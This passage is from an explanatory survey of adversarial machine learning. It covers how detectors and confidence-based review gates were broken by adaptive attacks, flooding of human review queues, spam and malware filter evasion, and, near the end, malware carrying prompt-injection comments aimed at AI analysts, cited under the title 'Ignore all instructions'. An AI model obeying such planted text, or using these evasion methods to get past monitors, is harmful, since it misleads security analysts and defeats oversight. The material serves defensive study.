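Other researchers built detectors to find signs of an attack that do not show up in the confidence score. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors from seven recent papers. They first ran their 2016 attack without adapting it to the detector, then designed a new attack for each detector it had not defeated. The table gives results for seven of the ten.

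| What the detector examines | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The image, using a second network (two detectors) | Caught about 98% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant flagging 40% of ordinary images | Always succeeded, with changes 10 to 13% larger |
| The classifier's inner layers, using a second network | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded, with changes 34% larger |
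| How much the image uses rare pixel patterns | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| How typical the last hidden layer's output is | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST, with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement when parts of the network are switched off at random | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, with changes 80% larger on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
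| The label after blurring the image | Removed 80% of the weakest attacks on MNIST | Succeeded with no larger changes |

The other three methods did worse. One discarded all but the main patterns in an image, and the resulting classifier was easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network. Another checked inner layers for unusual patterns and flagged 37 per cent of unaltered MNIST images at its first stage. The last, a statistical test that compares whole sets of images, couldn't tell 100 adversarial digits from 100 ordinary ones.

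To beat a detector that uses a second network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier. If the classifier has *N* labels with logits *Z*₁ to *Z*_N, and the detector's score *D* is positive when it flags the image, they define one extra label with the logit

*Z*_extra = (*D* + 1) · (largest of *Z*₁, …, *Z*_N)

Suppose the largest logit is 8, for "cat". If *D* is 0.5, the extra label scores 12 and wins, meaning the detector has flagged the image. If *D* is −0.25, the extra label scores 6 and "cat" wins. An attacker can treat the combination as an ordinary classifier with *N* + 1 labels and run a targeted attack on it, because an image that gets the target label has fooled both networks.

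One detector checks how typical an image's activations are in the classifier's last hidden layer. An attack on this detector started from an image that already fooled the classifier, then adjusted the image until the detector accepted it. The attack's objective included a penalty that was zero once the image looked more typical than half of the training images.

The detector that switches off random parts of the network was the hardest to beat. It runs the network 30 times and flags the image if the answers vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the merged classifier, the detector still caught 60 per cent of the attacks. They traced the failure to the detector's use of probabilities instead of logits, the same problem they had met in 2016. They then fixed many random versions of the network and looked for an image that fooled all of them, which succeeded 98 per cent of the time.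 They regarded this as the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, though the changes to CIFAR-10 images were still invisible.

### Who moves first

Several of these detectors worked well against an attacker whose method was fixed in advance, because attack methods leave traces unrelated to fooling the classifier. For example, the detector based on rare pixel patterns worked on MNIST because the digits sit in the middle of a black frame, and the usual attacks turned the frame slightly grey. An attacker who knows this can leave the frame unchanged.

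An attacker who designs the attack after the detector is in place can optimise against both the detector and the classifier. The image then has to fool both, which is usually possible because an image has thousands of values the attacker can adjust.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much. Carlini and Wagner simulated an attacker who knew the type of detector and trained a copy on different data. For one of the second-network detectors, 98 per cent of the images made to fool the copy also fooled the original. The changes to the images were only 4 per cent larger than the same kind of attack needed without a detector. A detector can still be useful against attackers who don't know it exists.

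### Detecting an attack and resisting it

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection has only a limited advantage over classification, even though a model can flag a picture as odd without identifying what it shows.

He calls a detector robust for a photograph *x* at distance *ε* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every image within *ε* of *x*, either gives the right label or declines. From any such detector he builds a classifier that never declines:

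1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it declines, search all the images within *ε*/2 of the input for one that the detector does label, and return that label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker moves *x* by at most *ε*/2. If the detector labels the resulting input, the label is right, because the input is within *ε* of *x*. If the detector declines, the search will find an image that the detector does label, because *x* is such an image and is within *ε*/2 of the input. Any image the search finds is within *ε*/2 of the input and therefore within *ε* of *x*, so its label is also right. Robust detection at *ε* therefore implies robust classification at *ε*/2, for at least the same share of photographs.

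Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect two flipped bits in a group of three but can correct only one.

The construction is useless as a practical classifier because it has to search too many images. If each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 4 steps out of 255, there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to consider, and no known shortcut is sure to find one that the detector accepts. But the construction uses the detector unchanged and needs no further training data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited more by a shortage of data than by a shortage of computation, since adversarial training can already reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. If he is right, a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier is as surprising as the classifier would be. He concedes that nobody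 knows whether unlimited computation would help.

He applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave no robust accuracy, he calculated a minimum by subtracting the false-alarm rate, the rate of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100 per cent. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed robust accuracy of at least 75 per cent for their 2019 detector on CIFAR-10, against changes of Euclidean length up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75 per cent robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best existing one reached only 30 per cent. The claims for another detector covered changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, which is enough for an attacker to turn one digit into another.

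Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which probably explains the inflated figures, and other researchers had already broken several of them. The test still works with newer numbers. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on the 2026 RobustBench leaderboard has 73.7 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, so anyone who claims much more than that for a detector at 16/255 is implicitly claiming a new record for classification.

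Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at *ε*/2 yields a detector that is robust at *ε*, if the defender declines every input that has a differently labelled image within *ε*/2. Searching for such an image is again impractical in general, and the detector also declines some unaltered photographs. Allowing a defence to decline inputs can therefore double the distance at which it works, but this added little accuracy in certified defences, where the figures are proven. A certified CIFAR-10 detector reached 37 per cent at 8/255, compared with 33 per cent for a certified classifier at the same limit.

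The theorem applies only to measures of distance that obey the triangle inequality. The usual way of measuring a sticker or patch doesn't, and Nguyen and colleagues' static isn't a small change to any photograph. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a model can detect either kind of attack.

### Attacks on the confidence alone

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing the label it predicts. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer, from underconfidence attacks, which lower its confidence in a right one. An underconfidence attack could shut down a service that passes uncertain cases to people, because the attacker can send it thousands of harmless pictures that all need review.

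Galil and El-Yaniv published the first such attack in 2021, according to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), which identified only one paper proposing a defence. Without changing an image classifier's labels, their attack lowers its confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. It worked against ensembles, networks with parts randomly switched off, and SelectiveNet, the selective classifier that failed against Goldwasser and colleagues' simulated spammer. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) formally requires the attack to leave the label unchanged.

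More elaborate estimates of uncertainty have the same weakness. A Bayesian neural network uses a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single setting, and estimates its uncertainty from how much the resulting predictions differ. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), small changes to MNIST digits shifted this estimate enough to spoil its use for spotting unfamiliar inputs. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends the attack to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Language models that state their confidence in words are vulnerable too. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that an attack shifted the stated confidence about as much when it had to preserve the answer as when it didn't.

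In the most thorough of these tests, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four vision-language models on three sets of questions about pictures. The attacker knew the model's parameters and could change each colour value by up to 8/255, but every character of the answer had to stay the same. They measured confidence in seven ways, including the probability of the answer's tokens and small classifiers that read the model's internal activations.

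Given a right answer and a wrong one, a useful confidence measure scores the right one higher more than half the time. On clean images, the median measure did so for 72 to 83 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and question set. Under attack, this fell to 9 per cent or less, so the wrong answer nearly always scored higher. Of the 84 combinations of model, question set and measure, 83 fell below 50 per cent under attack.

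That attacker knew which answers were right, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on the damage. They also tested an attacker who didn't know this and who lowers confidence that starts high and raises confidence that starts low. For the two measures they could test fairly this way, the figure was between 26 and 46 per cent. The stronger assumption is still plausible, because someone who chooses a picture can often see whether the answer is right.

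The next attack targeted a gate that accepts an answer only if the confidence is high enough. The gate's threshold was set to accept one wrong answer in ten on clean images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8 per cent of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. At each model's natural error rate, the gated system was less accurate than one that accepted everything. Training the internal classifiers against the attack made them harder to manipulate, but only by making them less informative about which answers were right.

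### Recent tests against adaptive attackers

Ensembles have kept failing since Nguyen and colleagues fooled three networks at once. A 2024 defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" gives a network noisy versions of an image at several resolutions and combines evidence from several of the network's layers. It appeared to have a robust accuracy of 62 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking and used standard adaptive attacks to reduce those figures to 11 and 14 per cent. The first version of their report had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the defence's limit.

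In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested their detector against attackers who knew about it. They left an ordinary classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it, the verifier, on images designed to fool both. The system rejects an image when the verifier gives the classifier's label a probability below a threshold, set to reject about 5 per cent of clean images. The table shows how often images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier.

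| Images | Attack type used in training, up to 8/255 per colour value | New attack, Euclidean length up to 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| House numbers | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51% | 38% |

Two other attacks with the 8/255 limit, which the verifier had not trained on, did no better than the one it had. That is encouraging, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that simpler detectors did substantially worse when attacked in the same way. The near-total failure in the last column is partly due to the larger changes the new attack could make. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in every colour value has a Euclidean length of 1.74, while the new attack was allowed 3.0. That limit is less generous for larger photographs, which may be why the results on STL-10 held up.

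Tramèr's formula translates the CIFAR-10 result into a robust accuracy of roughly 30 per cent at 8/255. That is no breakthrough, so the result passes his test easily and there is little reason to doubt it. But detection still lags far behind robust classification. The RobustBench leader is more than twice as accurate at the same limit, without declining to classify any images. It is also slightly more accurate on clean images than the classifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far started with, though it needed far more training data.

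Some new detectors are still given easier tests, in which no attacker is trying to evade the detector. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for example, evaluates a detector for vision-language models on familiar data, on unfamiliar data and on images from a different attack method. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke had often passed tests of this kind.

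Detectors that examine a user's query history have one better result. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports that an adaptive attack got past its detector only by adding a large amount of noise to the image, and counts this as a success for the defence. That is fair if a person will look at the image, but less so otherwise.

In these studies, detection worked best when a separate model that the attacker couldn't reach checked the answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used an independently trained model for this. The model was reliable when the attacker had to prepare the images on other models, less reliable when the attacker could query it, and as unreliable as the internal measures when the attacker had its gradients. An operator can keep the second model's parameters private, but its verdicts are harder to hide, because a user who learns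 that the system has declined an input also learns the second model's verdict on it.

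## Can people handle the cases the model passes on?

When a model declines an input, someone usually still has to decide how to handle it. The simplest option is to have a reviewer label it. Goodfellow suggests adding active learning, in which the system requests correct labels for suspicious inputs and trains on them. His memorisation defence can detect that the same picture keeps arriving, but it would need something like a reviewer's label to identify what the picture shows.

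### Choosing between the model and an expert

A confidence threshold refers every input on which the model is unsure, even if the reviewer would do no better. Learning to defer tries to avoid this by training the system to choose between its own answer and an expert's, where the expert may be a person or another model. In the form that Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025) use in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, the loss for one input is

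- 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 if it answers and is right
- *α* · (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + *β* if the system defers

Here *β* is the cost of consulting the expert, and *α* sets how much an expert's mistake counts compared with the model's. To keep the average loss low, the system should defer when

P(model wrong) > *α* · P(expert wrong) + *β*

Suppose *α* is 1, the penalty for consulting the expert is 0.05, and the expert gets 4 per cent of similar inputs wrong. The system should then defer when the model's chance of a mistake is above 9 per cent. Now suppose the model would get a blurred picture wrong 25 per cent of the time and the expert 30 per cent. The system should keep that case, although a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have referred it to the expert.

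In this form, *β* is the same for every referral, even though the expert may have no time left by the ten-thousandth of the day. Some variants add a limit on referrals.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day and refers 1 per cent of them to people, who spend a minute on each. The reviews take about 167 hours, which requires 21 reviewers working eight hours without a break. An attacker who adds 100,000 inputs that all trigger referral adds about 1,667 hours of work, enough to occupy another 208 reviewers.

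The original team of 21 can handle 10,080 cases a day, so one day of this attack leaves a backlog of about 99,900. A case joining the end of the queue waits ten days. Even if the attack stops, the team can clear only 80 backlogged cases a day and would need more than three years to catch up. A team of 30 would need about 22 days.

The less often a system passes on ordinary inputs, the more an attacker can add to the reviewer's load without sending more traffic. *GateDrain* (2026) measures this effect in a system where a small model on a device passes the inputs it is unsure about to a large model in the cloud, which acts as the reviewer. The small model passed on 46 per cent of ordinary inputs, so an attacker could raise the load from each request by a factor of at most 1/0.46, or about 2.2. In the example with human reviewers, the factor is 100.

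Even a factor of 2.2 caused long delays. The experiment kept total traffic at 50 requests a second and changed only whether the attacker's share consisted of ordinary or altered inputs. Without the attack, one honest request in a hundred took longer than 165 milliseconds. That threshold rose to 834 milliseconds when the attacker supplied 40 per cent of the traffic, and to 1,738 milliseconds at 50 per cent. A limit on the request rate would not have caught this, because the rate never changed.

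Security teams face a similar problem. Junior analysts review alerts, many of them false, and pass the ones they can't rule out to more experienced colleagues. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested an automated version in which a fast classifier reads every web request and passes suspicious ones to a slower tier, which could be a person or a larger model. They set the classifiers' thresholds to pass on about 5 per cent of harmless requests, then added about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters to each request. The attacks in the table are of types that the operator had not used to train the classifier or set its threshold.

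| Fast classifier | Attacks passed on | Padded attacks passed on | Harmless requests passed on | Padded harmless requests passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 98% | 100% | 4% | 97% |
| Jev (TypeSafe) | 99% | 99% | 5% | 43% |
| ModernBERT, trained on other attacks | 93% | 43% | 5% | 50% |
| Classifier based on short runs of characters | 58% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| OWASP Core Rule Set (hand-written rules) | 95% | 95% | 4% | 3% |

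A slow tier that can examine ten requests a second reaches capacity at about 200 ordinary requests a second. If the requests are padded, it reaches capacity at about 23 a second behind Jev and ten a second behind Clef. The hand-written rules resisted padding best, but they passed on only 66 per cent of recent exploits, compared with 97 or 98 per cent for Clef and Jev. Refusing long requests would turn away 7 per cent of the distinct genuine requests in the recorded traffic.

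No analysts took part in these tests, but the projected volumes indicate the workload. Kisielewicz and colleagues consider a service with ten million requests a day, of which 10,000 are attacks of an unfamiliar type. Under a different threshold rule, Jev would pass 60,507 requests a day to analysts. Reviewing them at one minute each would occupy about 126 analysts, and more than four in five of the requests would be harmless. ModernBERT would pass on 99,261 requests and still let 6,509 of the attacks through without review.

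### When the queue is full

A service with a full queue has to delay new cases, drop them, or decide them without review. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a data-processing pipeline that, under attack, had to either slow from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs a second or discard 96.7 per cent of its data. The pipeline already had a limited buffer and a confidence threshold as defences.

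For spam, a reasonable default is to put unreviewed messages in the spam folder, since most mail can wait and the recipient can still look there. Deleting them would be riskier because, as Gilmer and colleagues note, losing an important email is worse than receiving an unwanted one. An attacker could still hide other people's mail by flooding the review queue until all doubtful messages go to the spam folder.

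With urgent medical images, no automatic answer is safe. Suppose a hospital uses a model to find brain scans that show bleeding. If the hospital treats unreviewed scans as normal or leaves them waiting, a patient may die. Marking them all as urgent doesn't help, because doctors then can't tell which to read first. The hospital's best fallback is probably the procedure it used before it had the model, with doctors reading every scan in an order that clinical staff choose. It can do this because it has two advantages that an email provider lacks: the number of patients limits the number of real scans, and the hospital can trace each scan to the machine that made it.

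Services can also limit what enters the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models human review of AI-generated submissions and compares stronger supervision alone with a combination of a limit on submissions and a score for the burden of reviewing them. The combination postponed overload by a median of three years, but the advantage disappeared if the score's effect wore off within about six years. These figures depend on assumed parameters, not observations of reviewers. According to the paper, overload can also show up as a hidden collapse in review quality. In the earlier example, a manager could double the team's capacity on paper by allowing 30 seconds a case instead of a minute.

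### Google's advertisement reviewers

*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes a system of this kind that Google used against dishonest advertisers. They sold counterfeit goods, promised impossible weight loss, hid their prices, or sent people to pages that stole passwords or installed malware. Both kinds of mistake were serious, since a missed scam hurt users and a wrongly blocked advertisement hurt an honest business. Google therefore used its models to settle only the clear cases and to select doubtful ones for people to review.

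Many models scored each advertisement and the web page it led to. The most effective were linear classifiers, the same type as in the four-pixel example earlier. Engineers trained a separate classifier to tell each kind of bad advertisement from good ones, leaving out the other bad kinds because the kinds overlapped. For the hardest kinds, one model first removed the clearly harmless advertisements, and a more specialised model examined the rest. If the models' combined confidence was high enough, the system blocked or allowed the advertisement automatically. Otherwise, an expert might review it.

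Google first tried cheap crowd workers as reviewers, but their labels weren't good enough, so it used specially trained experts. It never had enough experts to settle hard cases, label training data, spot new scams early, check widely seen advertisements, and measure how well the whole system worked. These jobs required reviewing different advertisements. For example, an unbiased measurement would normally use a random sample, but nearly all the advertisements in a random sample are harmless, so reviewing them wastes the experts' time.

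Sculley and colleagues divided the advertisements in each language into new ones, recently blocked ones and all others, then sorted each group into bins by the models' combined estimate of how likely an advertisement was to be bad. They could then decide how many to review from each bin. Advertisements with middling scores were the most useful for training, and high-scoring ones that were still running were likely to be scams the automatic system had missed. The experts also reviewed some from every other bin, including advertisements the models had classified as safe.

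To choose within a bin, the system scored each advertisement by dividing its number of views by a random number between 0 and 1, and the experts reviewed those with the highest scores. For example, an advertisement with 900,000 views and a random number of 0.6 scores 1.5 million. One with 3,000 views scores higher only if its random number is below 0.002. Popular advertisements were therefore more likely to be reviewed, but an obscure one always had some chance. Google knew these chances, so it could correct for them and estimate how often people saw bad advertisements. Compared with drawing a separate sample for each job, this method increased the experts' effective impact by 50 per cent and produced unbiased measurements about ten times faster.

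The experts also searched for new scams and wrote rules to block them. The rules accounted for less than 4 per cent of the system's impact, but they could stop a new kind of attack within minutes of its discovery. Software monitored each rule and removed it when it stopped working. When a new scam needed its own model, the engineers used active learning, asking experts to label the advertisements closest to the model's decision boundary, and often needed only a few dozen labels.

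Google also checked the reviewers. Senior experts re-rated a sample of each reviewer's cases, and an independent group of senior experts checked the results. Ordinary users in large surveys consistently agreed with the experts overall.

People could review only a small share of the ads submitted to Google. ClickZ's *Google Removing More 'Bad Ads' From Platforms* reports that Google disabled more than 130 million ads in 2011, out of billions submitted. At one minute per ad, reviewing just two billion would take about 16,700 people a full working year.

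The paper is good evidence that classifiers and experts can work together against real attackers at this scale. It is weaker evidence of how well this worked, because Sculley and colleagues rescaled the published accuracy figures to protect sensitive data and did not report caseloads or review times. They also suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that human review makes it harder to reverse-engineer the filter with queries, as in Lowd and Meek's attack.

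### Attacks on the labels

Reviewers who label only the cases a model is unsure about will never see its confident mistakes. In Kisielewicz and colleagues' tests, ModernBERT's training data did not include path traversal, an attack that tries to read files outside the folder a website makes public. Over ten training runs, the model gave between 37 and 60 per cent of these attacks less than a 5 per cent probability of being malicious. If reviewers had labelled only uncertain cases, those attacks would not have been used to train the next version of the model.

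Google's practice of reviewing something from every bin is a remedy. In the example service with a million inputs a day, checking one in a thousand of the 990,000 confident answers would require only about two more reviewers. If an attacker repeated one successful input 10,000 times, those reviewers would see about ten copies, and the chance of missing every copy would be about one in 22,000. But an attacker who needed to succeed only once would still avoid the check 99.9 per cent of the time.

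Attackers might also try to influence what the reviewers label. They could use up the reviewers' time with inputs near the decision boundary that nobody else would send. They could also send inputs that people mislabel, and if those labels entered the training data, the evasion attack would become a poisoning attack. Sculley and colleagues similarly worried that if anonymous volunteers did the labeling, dishonest advertisers could volunteer and corrupt the labels.

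### Attacks on the choice of expert

A system that has learned to defer gives the attacker another target, the component that chooses who answers. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which engineers train the model and the experts first, then train a router to choose between them. An attacker can slightly perturb an input so that the router sends it to the wrong expert. If a specialist doctor charges for each case, the researchers suggest, an accomplice could steer extra cases to that doctor and share the fees.

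They tested this on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts who were right 94 per cent of the time in their assigned categories. One expert covered only a few categories, and the attacker knew which expert that was. The perturbations did not affect the experts' answers, so the lost accuracy came from bad routing. In a later paper, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues attacked systems that learn to answer and defer at the same time, including one for DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images.

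| Task | System | Unaltered images | Attack that aims for any loss | Attack that aims for a chosen outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, separate router | Undefended | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, separate router | Defended | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained together | Undefended | 82.7% | 27.5% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained together | Defended | 75.6% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
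| DermaMNIST, trained together | Undefended | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.1% |
| DermaMNIST, trained together | Defended | 81.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% |

The figures are the accuracy of the whole system, including the experts' answers. In the last column, the attacker steered CIFAR-100 images to the weak expert and chose a random outcome for the others.

Both defences resemble adversarial training. For each outcome, either a label or an expert, they search for the small change to the input that most alters the gaps between that outcome's score and the others, then penalise the system for how much the gaps change. With ten labels, three experts and ten search steps per outcome, this takes 131 times as much computation as ordinary training.

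The improvement is large, but the comparison favours the defences because the undefended systems had no adversarial training. The defences' designers also ran the tests, which often inflates results, as earlier sections described. The experts were programs with fixed accuracy and a fixed fee, so these experiments don't show what happens when an attacker sends a human expert more cases than they can read.

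The assumption that the perturbation doesn't affect the expert may also be too optimistic. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes an attack that pushed images from a small model to a larger one in the cloud and cut the larger model's accuracy on those images from 90.6 to 82.4 per cent. The attacker could do this without seeing either model's scores, by observing where the system sent each image at most 31 times.

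### Fooling the reviewer

People can be fooled too. Gilmer and colleagues mention camouflage, disguises and misleading lighting. They add that whether someone notices an altered image depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look closely.

Altered images can influence people as well as models, at least slightly. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people images for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. Perturbations designed to fool several image classifiers at once made people choose wrongly more often. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues let people compare two altered versions of the same picture for as long as they liked and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of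 255.

These experiments forced people to choose, so a small bias could show up even if nobody believed they were looking at a cat. Such a bias is far less serious than the near-certain failure of an undefended model. A reviewer with a full minute and the option of saying "neither" should be much harder to fool with faint pixel changes. Bartoldson and colleagues' small study of people looking at attacked CIFAR-10 images also suggests this.

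Deceptive content is probably a greater danger. Sculley and colleagues found that untrained people often struggled to tell harmful advertisements from honest ones. Some attacks on websites are even harder to recognise, because they look like ordinary requests to log in or reset a password. To judge such a request, reviewers need time and, as Kisielewicz and colleagues point out, knowledge of the state of the application it was sent to.

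Human review can still remove the attacker's reason to fool the model. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a proposal to alter a licence plate slightly so that traffic cameras misread it and its owner avoids fines. But people can review the photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can challenge it in court. If a person can still read the plate, the misreading only leads to a human review. A driver would do better with a clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, a retractable cover or some fake mud, which all make the plate unreadable to the reviewer as well as the camera.

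The same reasoning applies to a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will see the difference, and the bank will reverse the payment sooner than it would for a good forgery. An intruder at a guarded door would rather have a convincing mask than patterned glasses that fool only the face-recognition system, because the guard can compare the visitor with the photograph the system matched.

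## Do real attackers behave like those in the research?

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker had a copy of the model or could query it thousands of times, and had to fool it with a small change to an image. The best records of what attackers do outside the laboratory come from spam, phishing and malware, because these attackers have to send their work to strangers, and some recipients keep copies.

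### Spam

In the early 2000s many people installed email filters that learned from their own mail. A Bayesian filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages, then combines the evidence from all the words in a new message. In the simplest version, each word multiplies the odds that the message is spam. Suppose the text of an advertisement makes it 1,000 times as likely to be spam as not. Adding a word that is twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam halves those odds. Ten such words make the odds about even, and fifteen make the message look 33 times as likely to be legitimate as spam.

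Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers were already adding innocent words and cutting incriminating ones, but that his own filter was still more than 99.7 per cent effective. The spammers had to guess which words a stranger's filter would count as innocent, and a random dictionary word is unlikely to be one of them.

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a free spam filter called POPFile, showed in 2004 that a spammer could find words that get spam past a filter by trial and error. He sent himself thousands of messages padded with extra words and identified the words that worked against his own filter. In *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) quotes a critic who thought this work was unnecessary because a spammer could take suitable words from the victim's own web pages and mailing-list posts.

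Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, judged Graham-Cumming's method too much work to use against one person, but possibly worthwhile against a large group that shares a filter. The spammer also has to learn which messages got through. A spammer who puts a remote image in the message can detect when it is loaded, but not whether a person read the message or whether the filter had marked it as spam.

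Wittel and Wu tested an attack that takes less effort and needs no feedback. They took one short spam message, padded it with random words, and ran 1,000 versions of each length through two filters. The table shows how often SpamBayes, one of the two filters, labelled the message legitimate.

| Words added | Dictionary words | Common English words | Common words, after training on the original message |
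| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 94.3% | 73.5% |
| 200 | 26.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 85.8% | 100% | 100% |

The other filter, CRM114, caught every version of the message, and adding common words tended to raise the message's spam score. A spammer who doesn't know which filter a recipient uses therefore can't tell whether adding them will help or hurt.

Many spammers used cruder tricks. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* cites misspellings such as "V1agra", which people can read but a basic word filter may miss. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, shows how spammers split text into fragments and used table cells to reassemble it on the screen. Later in the decade, many spammers put the whole advertisement in a picture, which left text filters with no text to analyze. Tricks like these can backfire against a filter that learns because, as Wittel and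 Wu point out, most of what the tricks produce appears only in spam. "V1agra" therefore soon becomes a strong sign of spam.

Phishers are now trying to fool language models with padding. In 2026 IT Brew described phishing emails that contained a large block of harmless text in a font too small for people to see. One included an Adidas newsletter and another a whole romance novel. Luke Wescott of Sublime Security, the email security company that spotted the tactic, had seen a few dozen distinct cases in one week, but none that worked. A filter could also treat a large block of hidden text as a sign of phishing.

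### Malware that still has to run

Malware authors can rewrite their code as freely as they like, but each version has to run and do its damage. Altering a program's bytes can make it crash, whereas an image is still an image whatever its pixel values are. Changing the working parts of a program takes skill and testing, and adding material that the program never uses is much easier.

In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues built this constraint into an attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. The attack looked for the counts *x* that solve

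minimise *g*(*x*) − (*λ*/*n*) · Σᵢ *k*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*), with *x* ≥ *x*₀ and at most *d* keywords added

Here *g* is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look malicious, and *x*₀ is the original file. The sum measures how closely the new file resembles *n* harmless files that the attacker has collected. The function *k* decreases with distance, at a rate set by *h*. The attacker gives resemblance a weight of *λ*, and when *λ* = 0, the attack only lowers the score.

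Biggio and colleagues trained detectors on half of a set of 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, tested them on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. They set each detector to flag 0.5 per cent of harmless files. Against a linear detector, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade it. A linear detector gives each keyword a fixed weight, so the attack kept adding the keyword whose weight helped most. An attacker could find that keyword by trial and error.

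Neural networks looked much safer when *λ* was zero only because their scores hardly changed around most malicious files, which left the attack with no slope to follow. The resemblance term gave the attack a direction, and it then succeeded far more often. A substitute detector trained on 100 files labelled by the target worked nearly as well, so the attacker did not need a copy of the target.

The experiment altered keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues say that making a real file with the required counts is straightforward, but they do not report opening the altered files to check that the malicious code still ran.

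Six years later, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, found a similar weakness in Cylance's commercial antivirus program, which relied on machine learning. According to Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Cylance's developers had apparently taught the program to ignore a particular video game, perhaps because it kept flagging the game by mistake. Skylight found that adding text from the game's files to malware made the program much less likely to flag it.

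SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* reports that Cylance's antivirus product missed almost 90 per cent of 384 malware programs altered by adding text, including all ten of that month's most common. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gave the reported success rate as about 85 per cent and Cylance's own estimate as 50 per cent. It considered the effort low at either rate, because even unsophisticated attackers could add the text without rewriting the malware.

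In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris call this a rediscovery of the old attack on spam filters, in which spammers added innocent words to their messages. They class it as a flaw that criminals had clear reason to exploit, though there may be no confirmed case of them doing so.

Some malware authors now add text to their files to influence the language models that help analysts examine suspicious files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 such samples from four malware families, which the security group Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In the earliest, the attacker added a comment telling any AI reading the file that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers. The comment has no effect when the script runs, so it can't break the malware.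 The attack could work because a model may mistake text inside the file for instructions from the analyst.

The most effective of these techniques shifted the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of Talos's test runs. Adding such a comment takes a malware author almost no effort, so even that rate may make it worthwhile. But the text has to be readable to work, so a defender can search for it. Talos found the prime-number comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four people.

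### Looking for gradients in the wild

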